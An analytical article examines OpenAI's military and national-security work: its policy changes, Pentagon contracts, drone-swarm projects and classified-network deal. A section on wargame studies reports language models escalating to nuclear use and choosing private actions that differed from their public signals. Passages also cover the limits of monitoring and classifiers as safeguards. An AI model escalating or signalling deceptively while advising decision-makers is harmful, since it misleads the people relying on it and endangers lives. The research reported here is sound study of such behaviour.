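# The debate over OpenAI's military and national-security work

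## From a ban on military use to Pentagon contracts

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy, which it can change without its customers' consent, banned "military and warfare" uses. The company has since become a supplier to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

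Critics say OpenAI's military and national-security work departs from the company's founding mission, brings its models close to weapons and surveillance, and feeds an arms race. Defenders say that democracies need frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to protect themselves, and that elected governments should decide how to use it.

### The January 2024 rewrite

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's policy page banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", listing "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. OpenAI then rewrote the page and removed "military and warfare", as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new policy still prohibited customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. On a plain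 reading, the old wording barred armies from using ChatGPT for any purpose. Under the new wording, an army could use it for payroll, procurement or planning, as long as nobody used it to make weapons or hurt people.

The company did not announce the deletion. Its changelog entry for that day mentions only an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*.

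OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because everyday users could now build their own chatbots with its tools. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wished to pursue national-security uses that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools made with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to a fuller statement in Verdict, OpenAI was already working with DARPA to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. OpenAI said it was unclear whether its earlier ban on "military" use would have allowed this work.

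These explanations are hard to reconcile, because the first describes an editorial cleanup and the second a substantive change to allow work that the old rule might have excluded. The rewrite was meant to bring clarity, yet Felix declined to say whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use. Felix did say definitively that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property.

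Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Intercept that the remaining language was vague and left open how OpenAI would enforce it. She also questioned the timing, given the use of AI systems for targeting in Gaza. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, thought the company had shifted from judging whether uses were safe to judging whether they were legal. She pointed out that much weapons work is lawful and that language models still produce false information.

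Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argued that banning "weapons" instead of "military and warfare" would let OpenAI support the operational systems around a weapon, as long as its product was not itself a weapon. She thought it disingenuous to help build warfighting platforms while denying any part in weapons, because command-and-control systems are as much a part of a weapon as the warhead is. Much of OpenAI's work for the Pentagon since then has been this kind of operational support.

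### From ChatGPT Gov to GenAI.mil

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot for US government agencies, in January 2025. R&D World described it as another way for agencies to access the company's frontier models. That April, chief executive Sam Altman appeared at Vanderbilt University with Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member and former head of the National Security Agency. Altman said the company did "really want to engage in national security areas", as Newsio (2025) reported.

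The Pentagon's public list of contracts first included one with OpenAI on June 16, 2025. The two parties described it differently. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) states that OpenAI would develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the running of a large organisation. OpenAI (2025) announced the contract as the first partnership of OpenAI for Government, a new programme that brought its public-sector work, including ChatGPT Gov, under one name. The company wrote of transforming the Pentagon's "administrative operations": health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchases, and "proactive cyber defense". It added that every use had to comply with its usage policies.

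Both descriptions can be accurate, but anyone who read only OpenAI's announcement would have missed half of the contract's stated scope. Everything on OpenAI's list fits under "enterprise", though cyber defense may reach further, and nothing on it would naturally be called warfighting. Breaking Defense, in *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), took the contract to cover frontline operations as well as back-office work.

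The contract was also much smaller than the headline figure of $200 million, which was a ceiling. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at the start, about one percent of that amount. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a contract record last modified on March 31, 2026, shows an extension to June 2027 and total commitments still at about $2 million. This suggests the agreement was a small pilot, and it is hard to argue that its revenue alone pulled OpenAI away from its mission. However, a company might accept a small pilot in the hope of larger work.

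GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools, made OpenAI's product available to far more people. The Pentagon opened the site in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), dated February 9, announced that the company would join the portal, which it said had 3 million civilian and military users. Later that month, OpenAI made a separate agreement to deploy its models on classified networks.

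ChatGPT did not go live on the portal until August 31, alongside Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Lopez reported the launch for the Pentagon's news service in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. It followed months of security testing, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The product, ChatGPT Mil, handles only unclassified work, including "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. One official told Nextgov that Gemini was good for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work.

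None of this puts a chatbot in charge of a weapon, but the Pentagon treats the portal as more than office software. In a December memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all personnel that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", as Fortune (2026) reported. The Intercept argued in 2024 that a language model that writes code or processes orders for an armed force still aids an institution whose main purpose is lethality. Whether that counts against OpenAI depends on whether one judges each use or the customer as a whole, and the two sides often disagree about which to judge.

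### The rules in force now

OpenAI has rewritten its policy again since 2024. The October 2025 version, *Usage policies* (2025), required the company's approval for national-security work. The current version, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20, 2026. It bans "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons", and separately bans use for national-security, intelligence and law-enforcement purposes "without our review and approval".

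A further clause qualifies both by saying that OpenAI may exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions", case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. The company gives national security as an example of work it may approve this way, and the text does not rule out exceptions to the weapons ban. An approved government partner is therefore bound by the terms it agrees with OpenAI rather than by the flat prohibition that applies to ordinary customers.

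In July 2026, OpenAI published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* and an accompanying statement of principles, which set out its limits for such partners and apply to its existing Pentagon work. OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including the use of force) made without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. It does not rule out offensive military operations. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of the process call for "heightened scrutiny". "Appropriate human judgment" requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of a system's use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, but not to approve each of its actions.

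### The charge of mission drift

Critics who accuse OpenAI of drifting from its mission usually cite the Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles for pursuing that mission. In it, OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's benefit, and not to enable any use that would "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It adds: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first.

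The military ban appeared only in OpenAI's usage policy. The Charter does not mention armed forces, weapons or war. Its passage about a "competitive race" is about AGI developers racing without enough time for safety precautions.

OpenAI's mission statement has changed less than some critics suggest. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compared the versions in the company's tax filings. The 2022 and 2023 filings described building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 filing, released in November 2025, shortened the aim to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The loss of "safely" alarmed Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, who said it would be harder to hold the boards to account for safety. Yet the shorter wording matches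 the mission sentence in OpenAI's Charter, and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) used it again in April. None of the versions Gioino reprinted mentions military work.

The term "mission drift" combines three claims that need different evidence: that OpenAI broke a promise, that it changed a rule it was free to change, and that its military work conflicts with its mission.

The deletion of the ban is weak evidence that OpenAI broke a promise, because the ban applied to customers and the Charter did not commit the company to keeping it. Critics now have a stronger case against OpenAI's 2024 reply that it had clarified its rules and kept the prohibition on weapons and harm. Felix's assurance about weapons and injury expressly covered the military, but in 2026 OpenAI declined to rule out targeting or offensive operations. A spokesperson's account of current rules does not commit a company to keeping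 them, so anyone who took the assurance for a red line, a use that a company will not allow whatever the customer asks, was mistaken. OpenAI acknowledges that its position has changed. It calls the 2026 principles "an evolution in our approach" and attributes them to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the threats that countries face.

OpenAI was free to change the rule, but it can fairly be criticized for how it did so. The company tells customers that it updates its policies as it learns, and its changelog lists fourteen entries since February 2021. In April 2026, Altman promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The January 2024 rewrite would not have met that standard, and its changelog entry still doesn't mention the deleted ban. OpenAI did better in 2026, when it published its national-security principles and recorded the new approval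 rules in the changelog. But it can still revise its rules, so limits that exist only in a policy or a statement of principles could disappear as the ban did. OpenAI also expects individual decisions to build up a kind of "case law", which it has promised to share internally but not to publish.

The serious question is whether military work conflicts with OpenAI's mission, and the Charter does not settle it. Critics can argue that a company whose duty is to humanity should not strengthen one country's armed forces against others, and that military power is a clear case of concentrated power. OpenAI concedes part of this, writing in its principles that powerful AI in the hands of any government "risks concentrating power" and that its duty to humanity makes its interests broader than any one government's. But it argues that denying AI to the United States and its allies while authoritarian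 states obtain it could tip the global balance against democracy and human rights. On this view, arming one side can serve everyone, and accountable governments should make the hard choices about force and privacy, within the company's stated limits.

That argument depends on a forecast about rivals and on trust in the governments concerned, and the Charter gives no way to test either. Its word "unduly" also leaves OpenAI to judge how much concentration of power is too much. Helping with medical appointments or defending software is easy to reconcile with the mission. Targeting is much harder to reconcile, because whether it benefits humanity depends on who is fighting whom, and why. The pilot and the chatbot on GenAI.mil are weak evidence that OpenAI's military work conflicts with its mission. OpenAI's refusal to rule out targeting in principle is stronger evidence, though it does not show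 that anyone has used the company's models for targeting.

### Who can enforce the mission

Until October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm operated under an agreement that put its duty to the mission and the Charter above all else, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the company's restructuring. OpenAI then split into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, the OpenAI Group. A public benefit corporation must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders, but its board decides how to weigh them, as Ebrahim (2026) pointed out.

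The nonprofit foundation owns only about a quarter of the shares but appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the corporation has the same mission as the foundation, must publish the Charter, and needs the foundation's written approval to amend the mission. The corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on "safety and security issues". A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) said the outcome was contrary to the charitable mission but substantially better than OpenAI's first proposal.

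If a Pentagon contract is a safety and security issue, OpenAI's directors must ignore the revenue and consider only whether the work benefits humanity; otherwise, they may weigh that benefit against investors' interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue, and asked the company to reveal whether the safety committee had reviewed its Pentagon contract. The group also pointed out that all but one of the nonprofit's directors sit on the corporation's board, so they are largely overseeing themselves.

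Outsiders who think OpenAI has betrayed its mission have few ways to act on that belief. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, in this case "all of humanity". The California agreement binds only OpenAI and California's attorney general, and disputes under it go to a court in San Francisco. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over its turn to profit and lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late; the jury never ruled on the merits (Fortune, 2026). The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concluded from the case that relying on private individuals is a poor way to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. Critics of the Pentagon work would therefore do better to persuade the attorney general of California or Delaware,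 though neither state's published terms mention military use.

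## Drone projects with Anduril and in the Pentagon's swarm contest

On December 4, 2024, six months before its first listed Pentagon contract, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril Industries, a defense technology firm that makes armed drones, to protect American and allied forces from drone attacks. Just over a year later, two companies included OpenAI's technology in their bids for a Pentagon contest to control swarms of drones by voice. Both projects are test cases for Suchman's objection that a company that helps build a fighting system cannot deny having a part in the weapon.

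### Defending against drones with Anduril

The partnership paired OpenAI's models with Lattice, Anduril's software network. Defense One (2024) reported that Anduril expected the models to make large volumes of battlefield data usable, so that operators could assess drone threats faster and more accurately. According to Military Times (2024), the companies planned to train the models on Anduril's records of drone threats and counter-drone operations, and did not disclose any funding.

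The companies presented the work as defensive because it would protect people from attack. Their announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), said the work would help forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats". Stopping an uncrewed drone heading for a base is among the easiest military uses to justify, since it destroys a machine and may save lives. But the announcement also listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats troops face, and shooting down a crewed aircraft kills people, even in self-defense.

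The project also seemed to conflict with Felix's assurance, eleven months earlier, that nobody could use OpenAI's technology to destroy property, since a system that shoots down drones destroys property. The two are consistent only if OpenAI's part was limited to informing the operator, who then decided whether to fire.

The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, citing the Washington Post, reported that some OpenAI employees raised concerns about military use and questioned whether the technology could stay limited to defense permanently. Management replied that the collaboration covered only defensive systems. The employees' doubt was reasonable, because software that sorts sensor data and identifies threats could be used in much the same way in an attack. Any limit to defense therefore has to come from the agreement and the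 people who enforce it.

### The drone-swarm contest

The second project was openly about attack. On January 13, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, opened a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". It ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of US Special Operations Command. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes software that would translate a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution". One official said the software would "directly impact the lethality" of the Pentagon's autonomous vehicles.

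Each drone now needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. The orchestrator would let one servicemember without special training direct a group of drones, robot boats and ground vehicles in plain English. The organisers planned five phases over six months, starting with software and moving to real vehicles. Later phases call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

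OpenAI did not bid under its own name. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had selected two defense technology companies working with OpenAI. One was Applied Intuition, which makes autonomous vehicles; Bloomberg did not name the other. According to the submission document described in Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, the Applied Intuition bid limited OpenAI's role to "mission control", which converts a commander's voice and other instructions into digital ones. OpenAI's technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the two bids included the company's open-source technology and that OpenAI would make sure any use complied with its usage policy.

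xAI and SpaceX, which had agreed to merge, won a place in the contest and planned to work on the entire project. Anthropic also submitted a bid, but the Pentagon did not select it, and Bloomberg could not establish why. Anthropic's Claude models would have helped coordinate the fleet as well as translate orders, a larger role than the one reported for OpenAI, but would not have chosen targets. According to ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a copy of Bloomberg's report, Anthropic thought this did not cross its red line on fully autonomous weapons because a person could still monitor and stop the system.

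Google won a place in the contest but withdrew on February 11. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Bloomberg's story, reprinted by UAS Vision as *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, also reports that several Google workers on the project were disappointed. The timing suggests that ethical concerns played a part, but Google has not confirmed this.

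The Pentagon has not yet named a winner. On November 19, ten months after the launch, it said it would publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

### One order, from voice to drone

Whether translation can be kept apart from targeting is easier to judge by following a single order. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) gives examples from the contest guidance. In one, the commander tells the vehicles to hold position, conserve battery and await further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The contest documents and Bloomberg's account of the Applied Intuition bid suggest roughly this path:

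| Step | What happens | OpenAI's reported part | How an error could change what the drones attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order | The commander speaks. | None | The commander words the order vaguely. |
| 2. Translation | Software recognises the words and converts them into digital instructions. | Yes | The software mishears the line's name, loses the word "unless" or gives "threat" too broad a meaning. |
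| 3. Planning | The orchestrator gives each vehicle a task and revises the plan as conditions change. | None, though the boundary with step 2 is unclear | The plan sends armed drones to the wrong place. |
| 4. Identification | Sensors and software judge which objects match the instructions. | None | The system takes a civilian truck for a threat. |
| 5. Attack | A person or the system authorises an attack, and the drones carry it out. | None | Nobody catches the earlier mistake. |

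For OpenAI, the relevant errors are those at the second step. If the software translates "threat" as "vehicle", the drones may attack a civilian truck even if every later component works perfectly. The sample order also does not say whether the drones should report, follow or attack a threat once it crosses the line. Asking the commander would be cautious, but the contest calls for a system that can adapt its plan without stopping for new instructions, partly because enemy jamming may cut the link.

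*Drone-Megaddon 2026* proposes a design for voice-controlled drones that separates these tasks into three layers. The first translates the operator's words into commands. The second takes a phrase such as "follow the red sedan" and finds the car in the drone's video, and the third gives each drone its own position. The drones could follow the wrong car if the first layer passed on the wrong description or the second misidentified the car. Only the first layer's error would fall within OpenAI's reported role.

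How much a mistranslation matters depends on how people choose the targets. In a Pentagon experiment on January 8, apparently a related effort, a lead drone and three expendable ones struck three simulated tanks. Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated them, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. A garbled order to move may do little harm if operators mark targets on a screen, but if they name targets aloud, a mistranslation could change which target the drones strike.

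### Component or weapon

The argument that OpenAI supplies a component and does not build a weapon has some merit. On the reported terms, its software would not fly a drone or decide when to attack, and similar software could direct drones in a search and rescue. Some defense officials wanted the same limit. They told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate and should not control the drones' behavior, and worried about what could happen if it turned speech into operational decisions with no human involved. OpenAI's partners could also leave before the later phases, since continuing depends partly on each participant's interest.

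But a component maker usually knows what its component is for. The Pentagon said at the outset that the interface would affect lethality, and the published phases run through to the end of an attack. A language model also interprets an officer's order, so it can change the order's meaning before any human or machine acts on it. That distinguishes it from a military radio, whose manufacturer few people would call an arms maker. A radio can also garble an order, but it leaves the interpretation to the person who hears it.

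OpenAI's translator is not a weapon on its own, as the company says, but it would be part of the weapon's control system. Even without "targeting authority", it would influence what the drones attack. Separating translation from targeting protects people only if someone checks both the translated order and the target before the attack. OpenAI's July 2026 principles would not guarantee this check, because they do not require a person to approve each action.

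It is also unclear how OpenAI could keep its promise about the usage policy. A partner can run open-source models on its own machines, where OpenAI may be unable to see the orders passing through them. According to the contest guidance, the orchestrator may eventually have to run on a disconnected device, which would rule out the server-side monitoring that OpenAI later relied on in its classified-network agreement. Jamming weakens Anthropic's reasoning too, since a person cannot stop a swarm that no longer receives messages. The organisers seem aware of the problem, as their guidance requires the system to show operators how much contact they really have, to prevent "false assumptions of control".

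### Tests of language models in military decisions

The Pentagon plans to use AI for more than translation. Manson reported that in its January 2026 strategy, the department seeks to use AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to targeting. Critics of such plans often cite simulations in which language models escalated conflicts.

The first well-known results, from 2024, are for models that are now old. Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations and found that most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

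In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident.

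Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games. The models also often used nuclear weapons. Claude crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

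GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. That is worrying for any system meant to advise people under time pressure, but Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the effect of time alone is uncertain. The sample is also small, and the game gave one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant character.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with simpler questions. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, choosing from fixed options shown in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten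 or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight chose these options most often when advising North Korea. The models rarely refused, so their safety training did little to keep them from answering.

The most useful finding for military buyers is that all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An officer who asks only once can't tell that the same question might produce a different answer a minute later. Some of this variation may reflect hard choices with no correct answer, and Jensen and colleagues did not try to judge which choices were right. A spoken order usually has far fewer correct translations, so the 43% figure is not an estimate of how often a drone system would misread one.

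Neither study had a human officer review the model's answer before it took effect, so they can't show how often a trained officer would reject bad advice or whether the officer would decide better without the model. They can show what a model tends to recommend and how easily a change of wording, country or deadline shifts its advice. A more relevant test of OpenAI's part in the swarm contest would measure how often the software mistranslates orders amid noise and jamming, and how often operators notice the errors before the drones act.

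## The February 2026 agreement for classified networks

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered a new Pentagon policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its bans on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its talks with the Pentagon collapsed at the end of February. Within hours, on February 27, Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the deal reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

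OpenAI had previously done only unclassified government work. On February 28, it published an explanation with extracts from the contract. OpenAI wrote that the military needs strong AI models because potential adversaries are adopting them, and that it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Critics argued that the contract still allowed surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI then published additional wording on March 2. Neither side has released the full contract.

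### Red lines and clauses

OpenAI named three red lines. It would not allow anyone to use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. The contract instead lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes," subject to conditions.

| OpenAI's red line | The February clause | What the clause leaves open |
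|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, as consistent with named surveillance laws | Monitoring with some limits, and data that does not count as private |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of these weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Cases where no such rule applies, or where a person shares in the direction |
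| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

The red lines are flat prohibitions, but the contract's clauses are only as strict as the rules they refer to. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrote that the company accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording but insisted that the contract spell out the relevant laws. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought words such as "unconstrained" fell short of a complete prohibition and were chosen to give leaders "optionality". Glover (2026) collected both views in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*

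### What the weapons clause forbids

The main Pentagon policy behind the weapons clause is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected. The directive bans neither kind, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area its operators intend. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from them.

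Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use in the field. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive systems that a person supervises, such as those that intercept incoming missiles at a base. The directive does not apply at all to systems that are not weapons, which could include software on a server that suggests targets to an analyst.

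OpenAI's clause applies where policy "requires human control", but the directive calls for human judgment and does not specify how much is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association wrote in 2026 that the standard was still not clearly defined. A commander who sends an approved autonomous weapon into a defined area for one hour has arguably exercised judgment, although nobody controls each attack. If that satisfies the directive, Pentagon policy does not require human control over those attacks, and the clause does not prohibit OpenAI's model from directing the weapon.

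The Pentagon's lawyers might read the clause more strictly, since the published extracts define neither "human control" nor "independently". But the clause is clearly weaker than the red line it is meant to implement.

### Whether the contract fixes today's rules

The clause would weaken further if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so its models must meet the current standards even if the government later changes them.

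The published text mostly does not support this. The contract dates the directive to January 25, 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The years in the names of the surveillance laws, such as the National Security Act of 1947, do not specify a version, and Congress has amended these laws many times. Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the policies from changing. An unpublished clause may do what OpenAI describes, but outsiders have only the company's statements to rely on.

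In a June 5 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Senator Gallego (2026) then asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision led to faster fielding of weapons, shorter testing or less human judgment over the use of force.

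A draft defense bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would write the directive's review process into law and require weapons that operators can supervise and stop. If Congress passed it, the Pentagon could no longer drop these requirements on its own, which would protect people better than a contract whose key terms are secret. But the bill would allow autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association noted that it also relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

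### Cloud servers, safety controls and cleared staff

Besides the contract, OpenAI cites three practical safeguards: it runs the models only on cloud servers, controls the safety stack (the training, filters and monitoring around a model), and has its own security-cleared staff work on the project.

Cloud-only deployment means OpenAI's models run on servers that users reach over a network, not on a drone or other device in the field. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device. Keeping models off devices is a sensible precaution against a drone that keeps fighting after losing its connection. Cloud-only deployment also lets OpenAI run and update classifiers, smaller programs that check requests and can block them.

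But targets can be chosen away from the drone. An unnamed source told The Verge that large models in the cloud do much of the identification, tracking and analysis before an attack, as Glover reported. An analyst could give a cloud model intelligence reports and satellite images, ask for a ranked list of targets and pass it to a crew or a weapon. Cloud-only deployment would not prevent this, and OpenAI's July 2026 principles do not rule out targeting either.

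In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly targeted a Chinese military ship because of an inaccurate, AI-generated intelligence report. Such an error can originate on a server far from any weapon. *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) recounts the case without saying which company's model was involved.

The safety stack is OpenAI's strongest reply, because it could block a use that the law permits. Mulligan wrote that the Pentagon did not ask OpenAI to change how its models behave. She said the Pentagon told the company it could build the model and refuse requests as it liked, but could not govern military operations through usage policies. She thought technical controls were often more reliable than contract clauses. If OpenAI trains its model to refuse to rank people for airstrikes, the model may refuse regardless of how the Pentagon's lawyers read the directive.

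This protection depends on what OpenAI chooses to block and whether its software detects it. The company has promised not to supply models without safety training, but it has not published a list of the requests its classified models refuse. A classifier may also lack the context to determine whether a table of coordinates shows the locations of enemy trucks or American commuters.

OpenAI has also promised to keep cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". It does not say that they will approve individual requests, or even see most of them. If they find a violation, OpenAI says it could terminate the contract. That threat is serious, but it would be awkward to carry out during a war.

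### A database of phone locations

An example makes the surveillance clauses easier to judge. Suppose a Pentagon office that protects military bases buys six months of phone-location records from a data broker. The records cover everyone who carried a phone near one base in Virginia, and most of those people are Americans. An analyst asks OpenAI's model to find phones that returned at odd hours and work out where each one is kept overnight.

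Under the February text, the office could probably do this:

- **The purchase is lawful.** Jain told Nolan that US law lets government authorities buy such data from brokers. He warned that using AI to analyse it in bulk could amount to mass surveillance that no law prohibits.
- **The data may not count as private.** The February clause restricted the handling of "private information", which did not clearly include data for sale from brokers, a gap noted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).
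- **The office can state a purpose.** If the search counts as an intelligence activity, it needs a "defined foreign intelligence purpose". Looking for foreign spies near the base would supply one.
- **The monitoring has limits.** The analyst is searching one area over six months, so the office can say that the monitoring is not "unconstrained".

The model could then list places where Americans sleep, without a warrant and without breaking the contract. Dave Kasten, head of policy at the research group Palisade Research, said that intelligence agencies had legal memos citing the same authorities for every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years.

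The March text changes the answer because it bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. It adds that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including through commercially acquired personal data. The analyst knows that most of the phones belong to Americans and asks the model to trace them anyway, so the tracking looks deliberate. The new wording therefore forbids something the law allows, and OpenAI deserves credit for getting it.

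The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave some room for searches that pick out Americans. Suppose the analyst asks only for phones that had also visited a particular foreign embassy. The model must search everyone's records to find them, and some of the phones it picks out will belong to Americans. The office could say it was looking for foreign agents and caught Americans by accident. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, made a similar criticism of the February text, pointing to Executive Order 12333, which lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad even when they sweep in Americans' data.

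OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. This affirmation is not in the two clauses that OpenAI published. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the agencies would need only "a follow-on modification", which could be a smaller step than a new agreement. The exclusion does not affect the Virginia example, because the office that protects bases is not an intelligence agency. Jain had made the same point before the March wording came out, saying that keeping some intelligence work out of the contract would narrow the use of the models without solving the problem, since other parts of the military can also analyse purchased data.

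Axios reported on March 3 that the two sides had agreed on the new wording but had not formally signed it. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the signed agreement reflected the three red lines. Evans stated them without the conditions in the published clauses.

### What the records lawsuit released

More of the contract became public in September 2026, when The Intercept obtained over 400 pages on the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The government released the files after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, and Biddle (2026) described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped with the case, has published the files online, though many are heavily redacted.

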